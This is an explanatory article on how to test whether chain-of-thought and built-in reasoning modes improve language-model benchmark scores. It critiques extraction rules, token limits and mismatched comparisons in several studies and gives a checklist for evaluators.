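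Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight smaller models had answered correctly. If those models answered directly, the filter removed questions that models could already answer without chain-of-thought, which would leave more room for chain-of-thought to improve scores. Gemma-7B was one of the eight, so the filter may have lowered its direct score in particular.

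On MMLU-Pro, the scoring program looks for two answer phrases and picks a random option if it finds neither. Experts who read 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers attributed 1% to answer extraction errors and 5% to the model not choosing an option. Together, these make up about 1.6% of all its outputs, so they can't explain much of a 19-point effect.

The MMLU scores are less certain, because Wang and colleagues describe their prompts and extraction rules only for MMLU-Pro. Published MMLU scores often come from different prompts. In one example from Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Google compared Gemini Ultra's score under an elaborate form of chain-of-thought with GPT-4's score under an ordinary five-example prompt. Such differences could easily produce an effect of a few points.

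Sprague and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running ten models on both tests with few-shot prompts. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on MMLU and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro. Nine of the ten models gained more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and nine gained at least slightly on MMLU. The larger effect on MMLU-Pro therefore holds up, but the claim by Wang and colleagues that chain-of-thought hurts on MMLU does not, so there is no good evidence of a reversal.

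A larger CoT effect is also a poor measure of a test's quality, since a test made entirely of long multiplications would have a very large one. To separate the effect of the extra options from that of the new questions, an evaluator could take the 6,810 MMLU-Pro questions that come from MMLU and run them with four options and with the full set, using the same prompts and extractor. Any change in the CoT effect would then come from the options. Comparing these questions with the new ones would show how much the new ones matter. Law, history, health and philosophy contain no new questions, so a large gain there couldn't come from added calculation problems.

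### A reversal that holds up

The study by Kurtulush still contains one reversal after its corrections. Chain-of-thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 68.0 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 28.7 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The GSM8K gain is solid, since it was still 65.4 points on a version with new names and numbers.

The loss on programming is harder to trust. The scoring program runs the model's code against tests, but it can extract the wrong text to run. It takes the longest marked block of code, which could be a usage example. If there is no such block, it treats the whole output as code, so any prose explanation would cause an error. The two conditions also had different token limits, 256 and 2,048. When answering directly, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.2%, which suggests that something besides ability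 still affects the scores.

An earlier error in the same test shows how large such effects can be. The program had left formatting markers in the code, which made working programs crash, and the larger model's direct score was 15.9% until Kurtulush removed the markers. A table that splits accuracy by problem depth still contains the old direct scores. Kurtulush calls the smaller model's loss genuine but unexplained. Sorting that model's failures into wrong results and code that didn't run would be a good test of whether the loss is genuine.

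Two of the tasks that Liu and colleagues tested provide a stronger case. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o lost 23.1 points on artificial grammar but gained 40.7 and 42.9 points on two sets of logical-inconsistency questions. Both tasks require a choice between two answers, so the number of options can't explain the difference.

Misreading is also an unlikely cause, because the grammar loss is too large for plausible scoring errors to explain and the high scores on the logic questions leave little room for such errors. Chance is also unlikely. With 4,400 grammar problems, the standard error would be about 1 point if the problems were independent, and the loss would still be clear if shared grammars tripled that error.

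This reversal is reliable for GPT-4o on these two tasks, but not every model shows it. Claude 3 Opus mostly lost accuracy on both.

### The order of checks

The first four checks can reveal faults that make a reversal appear where none exists. Readers can usually do the first seven checks with only the paper, but they need the stored outputs for the eighth.

1. Read the prompts. If the baseline also asks for reasoning, the study doesn't measure the effect of chain-of-thought.
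2. Find the extraction rule and apply it by hand to an answer that discusses every option before choosing one. If it returns the wrong option, treat any loss on multiple-choice questions as unproven.
3. Compare the token limits, and look for the share of outputs that reached them in each condition and task.
4. Compare the unparsed rates in the same way, and recalculate both effects with unparsed answers counted first as wrong and then as right.
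5. Look at each model separately. A score well below guessing, or a strong model far behind a weak one, often points to a scoring fault. See whether the average still holds without that model.
6. Compare the two task families for answer type, number of options, difficulty and the way the researchers selected the questions.
7. Check that one effect is clearly above zero and the other clearly below it.
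8. Read a sample of the questions that the model got right directly but wrong with chain-of-thought. If the reasoning ends in the correct answer, the error is in the scoring.
9. Look for the same reversal on other datasets from the same two families, preferably in a study that used a different extraction method.

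## How should models with a built-in reasoning mode be tested?

When a model's reasoning can be switched on and off, an evaluator can send the same prompt in both modes. This removes the mismatched instructions that distort many comparisons of prompts, but other differences remain. The software may wrap the question in a different template, the developer may recommend a different temperature, and most evaluators allow more tokens when thinking is on. Developers also train the model for each mode, so turning thinking off does more than remove the reasoning.

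The treatment check is also harder when the provider does not return the reasoning, because the evaluator can only count the billed reasoning tokens and time the responses. Neither measure shows where in the reasoning the model first reached its answer or whether the steps helped.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

| Comparison | What it measures | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
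| Thinking on or off in one model | The effect of the switch a user has | Template, sampling settings, token limit; the model may still reason with thinking off |
| Low or high effort in one model | The effect of more reasoning | Longer reasoning reaches the token limit more often; the model may reason at every level |
| A reasoning model or its separately trained sibling | Which of two released models does better | All the training that the two do not share, as well as settings and prompts |
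| A reasoning model with or without "think step by step" | The effect of an instruction | Both conditions contain reasoning, so only its length or style changes |

Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off is the closest equivalent to comparing chain-of-thought with direct answering, but only if the model stops reasoning when thinking is off. The tests of Qwen3-8B showed that a model may keep reasoning even then.

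### Palindromes and other character tasks

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested open models on small text operations, such as counting the characters in a string or recognising a palindrome. The models returned each answer in a single JSON field, at temperature zero. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings, half of them palindromes:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Effect of thinking |
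|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

The abstract quotes only the last row, so a reader could easily miss that thinking helped when the prompt had no examples.

The loss with four examples came from wrong answers, not extraction errors, since the program could read every answer. The reported odds ratio of 27.5 implies that the model got 55 strings right only with thinking off and 2 right only with thinking on. Nearly all the strings lost with thinking on were palindromes. The model failed to recognise 91 of the 400 palindromes with thinking on, compared with 37 with thinking off.

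It is less clear that reasoning caused the loss. The examples were earlier exchanges in which the assistant gave only an answer, so they may have led the model to skip or shorten its thinking. If so, it was using little or no reasoning in a mode its developer had trained for reasoning. Counting thinking tokens would test this, but the table of those counts in *SyntaxBench* covers only three models per task and omits Qwen3.6. Until someone runs that check, the comparison without examples is better evidence of reasoning's effect here.

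Two more comparisons in the same benchmark need a treatment check. Larni and colleagues report that thinking made no real difference to Google's Gemma 4 31B on the easier tasks. With four examples, its scores on three of them were identical to the decimal in both modes, and the log shows an average of zero thinking tokens in thinking mode, so Gemma probably never reasoned. But the log may be faulty, because it also records zero for GPT-OSS-20B on several tasks, and that model ran only in thinking mode. GPT-OSS-20B also scored 89% on the hardest core task, where no other model passed 43%. Either way, the comparison can't show that reasoning is useless for these tasks.

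DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 99.8% in thinking mode and 43.3% in "non-thinking" mode when finding the longest string in a list. This gap is almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the model reasoned in both modes. The "non-thinking" setting only stopped the software from recording the reasoning separately. It also had a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192, and 37.7% of its answers across the six tasks were unparsed.

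### Commonsense puzzles

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also compared models with thinking on and off, using 100 questions that people should find trivial. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Turning thinking on raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

These gains are too small to be reliable. The questions fall into 20 categories of five. If each category is treated as one observation, the changes Tang lists imply a standard error of at least 2.7 points for each model. On a Chinese translation of the same questions, thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points and Claude's by 3.3. The prompt also didn't forbid explanations, so the models could have reasoned in their visible answers when thinking was off.

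The paper also describes an "overthinking paradox", in which thinking helps with some kinds of puzzle and hurts with others. For GPT-5.4, thinking raised accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about social intent and lowered it by the same amount on everyday physics. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model matches only three runs. Each category would then have 15 answers per model, so 26.7 points is four answers, and two questions could account for the whole change. The gain on social intent is a little more believable because Claude improved there too, by 33.3 points. Claude's physics score did not change.

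### Separately trained siblings

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared small open models trained to think with "instruct" models, which developers train to follow instructions without a separate reasoning phase. The averages cover four models of each kind on the text benchmarks, and four thinking models against three instruct models on the image benchmarks:

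| Benchmark | Content | Instruct | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 | Logical reading questions | 58.4% | 54.1% | −4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and calculation | 51.5% | 51.4% | −0.1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 74.3% | 81.4% | +7.1 |
| MMMU | Images and specialist knowledge | 52.4% | 59.2% | +6.8 |
| VisualPuzzles | Visual logic | 29.7% | 36.5% | +6.8 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 66.6% | 77.5% | +10.9 |

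The apparent reversal on LogiQA2 isn't a comparison of reasoning with direct answering, because the instruct models also received chain-of-thought prompts wherever the benchmark software had them. On MATH-500, a judge model found explicit planning in 92% of the instruct models' outputs and 91% of the thinking models' outputs. The table therefore mostly compares two ways of training a model to reason, which would also explain why the gain in mathematics is much smaller than the gains from prompted chain-of-thought.

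Not all the pairs are closely matched, either. Among the text models, only Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B have thinking and instruct versions of the same family and size. One of the other "instruct" models is a base model with no instruction training, and it ran at temperature zero while its partner ran at 0.6. Nyandwi and colleagues report that the matched pairs alone give consistent results.

It is unclear whether the 4.3-point loss is more than chance. Each side has about 1,400 answers, which would give a standard error of 1.9 points if they were independent. But the claim is about kinds of model, and each side has only four models. The researchers also dropped the outputs they couldn't parse. Only about 1.4% of the text outputs were dropped, but they would matter if most came from one kind of model on one benchmark.

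Lucky guesses could account for the thinking models' entire loss to the instruct models on LogiQA2. Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the outputs, and it marked 11.8% of the instruct outputs as lucky guesses, meaning a correct answer from wrong reasoning, but only 4.4% of the thinking outputs. Without those answers, the thinking models would lead by 49.7% to 46.6%. The exact figures may be unreliable because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling. Nyandwi and colleagues explain the loss differently, saying that LogiQA2 rewards quick recognition of an argument's structure and that the instruct models took more shortcuts that worked.

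### Simulated survey respondents

Some market researchers use language models to predict how a particular person would answer a survey. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested this on 500 participants in a German household survey, giving three models information about each person and asking 183 further questions. Their comparison of "thinking" and "non-thinking" differs by model. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, they compared separately trained thinking and non-thinking versions. For Gemma 4, they used one model and added or removed a prompt template that asked for reasoning, which is closer to testing prompted chain-of-thought.

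The models received the background information either as a written summary or as the person's past answers, word for word. This table averages the effect of thinking over five amounts of information:

| Model | Accuracy, written summary | Accuracy, past answers | Correlation with real answers, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.9 points | +0.4 | +0.073 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.6 points | +1.2 | +0.036 |
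| Ministral 3 | +3.3 points | −0.2 | −0.015 |

Thinking changed no model's accuracy by more than 2 points when averaged over both formats. With written summaries, however, it lowered accuracy for Qwen and Gemma at all five amounts of information and raised it for Ministral at all five. An evaluator who tested only one model with one format could have reported either a gain or a loss.

Whether thinking appears to help also depends on the measure. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, so a model can score well by predicting a typical answer for everyone. Qwen 3 scored about 65% with no information about the person. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also got higher predictions, and on that measure thinking did help Qwen and Gemma. Thinking also made each prediction 21 times slower for Qwen, 5 times slower for Gemma and 3 times slower for Ministral.

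### Theory of mind

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, used three benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In HiToM, characters move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The model must say where the object is, or where one character thinks another thinks it is, with up to four such layers of belief. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states.

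The study mixes several of the comparisons described above. These are the differences between each reasoning model or mode and its partner, in points:

| Comparison | Type | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on or off | One model | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on or off | One model | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 | Siblings | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
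| o3 or GPT-4o | Different models | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| o4-mini or GPT-4o | Different models | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |

Thinking is associated with lower scores in every ToMATO row and higher scores in every ToMBench row. Both benchmarks test theory of mind, so that label is too broad to define a task family.

Gong and colleagues attribute the losses to "slow thinking collapse", in which long deliberation makes the model worse. Their main evidence is that wrong answers on HiToM tend to be long, with DeepSeek-R1's errors peaking at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. At four to five characters per token, that is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters, nearly the same range as the peak in errors. Many of those outputs may have been cut off before the model gave an answer.

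Truncation would also explain several other results. Questions with more layers of belief lead to longer reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 98.8% with no layers to 19.6% with four. When Gong and colleagues removed the answer options from HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. They conclude that the options lead reasoning models to match answers instead of working them out. That may be true, and their printed example shows a model searching the options for one that fits. But a question in the paper has 15 options, and a model that discusses them all will also reach the limit sooner.

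The baseline is also uncertain, because a HiToM prompt printed in the paper asks for a step-by-step analysis before the answer. If the models without built-in reasoning received the same instruction, the HiToM comparison is again between two kinds of reasoning.

### More effort, lower accuracy?

Gong and colleagues also varied the effort setting of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort and 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference.

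An effort comparison has one advantage over the sibling comparisons, which is that the model, prompt and scoring all stay the same. The loss of 14.5 points is also too large to be chance on 1,200 questions. But if the 2,048-token limit included o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would leave less room for the answer. The harm would then be greatest on the benchmark that needs the longest reasoning, which is where it was greatest. Nobody outside OpenAI can read o3's reasoning to see whether it finished, but an evaluator could find out whether the limit caused the loss by raising it and recording how many responses it cut off at each effort level.

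o3 may do some reasoning even at its lowest setting, so the result could show at most that a little reasoning was enough, not that o3 does better with none.

### Stopping the reasoning early

A more direct test of overthinking is to see whether the model had the right answer and then lost it. The evaluator saves the reasoning trace, cuts it at several points, such as every 500 tokens, and adds the marker that normally ends the thinking phase, so that the model has to answer from the reasoning so far. Each question falls into one of these groups:

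| Answer at the stopping point | Answer after the full trace | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Later reasoning changed nothing that counts |
| Wrong | Right | Later reasoning helped ("gained") |
| Right | Wrong | Later reasoning did harm ("lost") |
| Right | None | The model never finished ("unfinished") |

Questions that are wrong at both points make no difference to the comparison. If the program counts a missing answer as wrong, then

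$$\text{accuracy when stopped} - \text{accuracy with the full trace} = \text{lost} + \text{unfinished} - \text{gained}$$

where each term on the right is a share of all the questions.

Gong and colleagues ran a version of this test on open models by capping the reasoning at various lengths. On HiToM, Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% with uncapped reasoning and 70.6% with a cap of 1,500 tokens. The lost and unfinished questions together must therefore make up at least 22.5% of the benchmark, but we can't tell from the accuracies how many belong to each group. If most are unfinished, the cap helped mainly by forcing an answer before the model reached its output limit, rather than by keeping it from abandoning correct answers.

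A second intervention in the same study suggests that the main problem was unfinished answers. It ended the reasoning when the model was about to write "wait" for the third time, a sign that it was starting to check or change its work. This raised Qwen3-8B only to 55.7%. If checking and changing work were the main problem, cutting them off should have recovered more of the 22.5 points. A fixed cap guarantees an answer in time, but under the "wait" rule a model that rarely writes the word can still run out of tokens. The same rule raised a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM but barely changed most scores on ToMBench, where the reasoning is shorter.

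The best stopping point also differed by model and benchmark, so an evaluator should choose it on questions outside the test set.

Answer extraction can create a false loss in this test too, because the short answer after a forced stop is easier to parse than a full output. If the program recognised 99% of correct answers after a forced stop but only 85% after a normal ending, a model that was right on 75% of questions in both cases would seem to fall from 74% to 64%. To avoid this, the evaluator should add the same end marker and fixed answer phrase to the complete trace as to the traces that were stopped early.

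A model can continue reasoning in its visible answer after the forced stop, so that answer also needs a short length limit. With many stopping points, a model will also often give the right answer at least once by luck. If it guessed at random among four options at each of ten points, it would be right at least once on 94% of questions. Counting every question on which the model was ever right would then greatly exaggerate how many it could answer without guessing. A stricter count would require the same correct answer at several successive points.

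Models don't usually seem to lose a correct answer by reasoning further. When Scalena and colleagues stopped models that had already settled on an answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra reasoning was mostly unnecessary rather than harmful.

### Adding instructions to a reasoning model

"Think step by step" made little difference to the reasoning models in the Wharton study, but other instructions can matter more. Nyandwi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking with each of two prompts and with neither. One prompt told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant area of knowledge and notice missing information. The other told it to express doubt at every step.

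| Benchmark | No extra instruction | Match confidence to the reasoning | Doubt every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8% | 90.6% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 58.4% | 62.0% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.1% | 49.8% | 45.6% |

All three conditions contain reasoning, so these differences show that the way a model reasons can change its score by several points. They do not measure the effect of CoT itself. The paper notes that each prompt changes many things at once. Doubting every step probably also makes the reasoning longer, so it would be useful to know how often responses were truncated under each prompt.

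### Three conditions instead of two

When a model's built-in reasoning can actually be turned off, a good experiment uses three conditions: thinking off with an answer-only prompt, thinking off with a chain-of-thought prompt, and thinking on. Comparing the first two measures the effect of ordinary prompted reasoning, and comparing the last two shows what the built-in mode adds to it.

Gong and colleagues report most of the needed comparisons for Qwen3-32B on HiToM. With thinking off, a chain-of-thought prompt raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 64.7%, while thinking mode scored 68.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from writing steps of any kind. However, the figures come from two parts of the study, and the model's score with thinking off and no added prompt was 52.5% in one part and 58.6% in the other, so the built-in mode's 3.3-point advantage is well within the uncertainty.

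All three conditions need the same final answer line and a high enough token limit. Developers often recommend different temperatures for the two modes. Evaluators who want to know what users will experience should follow those recommendations. Those who want to isolate the effect of reasoning should also run both modes at the same temperature. Given the palindrome result, it would be sensible to test both with and without solved examples, and to count thinking tokens in every condition.

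### Does the task pattern hold for newer models?

Prompted chain-of-thought helps most with mathematics and much less with knowledge and commonsense. Newer comparisons of models with and without thinking mostly show the same pattern. Thinking models lead on MATH-500 and MathVista and tie on MMLU-Pro. Their gains on commonsense puzzles are within the noise, and models predict survey answers about as accurately with thinking as without it. The image benchmarks fit this pattern less well, since thinking models gained nearly as much on MMMU as on MATH-500.

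A thinking model's advantage over its instruct version in mathematics can also shrink as models grow. On MathVista, Nyandwi and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3-VL led the instruct version by 18.3 points with 2 billion parameters but by 1.7 with 32 billion. Larger instruct models can also write out solutions, and do so better than small ones, so the narrower gap doesn't show that larger models no longer need steps for mathematics.

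Evidence on the strongest models is limited. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable models in these on/off comparisons, were tested only on the set of 100 commonsense puzzles. Switching on their thinking would probably improve their mathematics results substantially, but the evidence for this comes from smaller and older models. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, always think, so evaluators can only compare effort levels.
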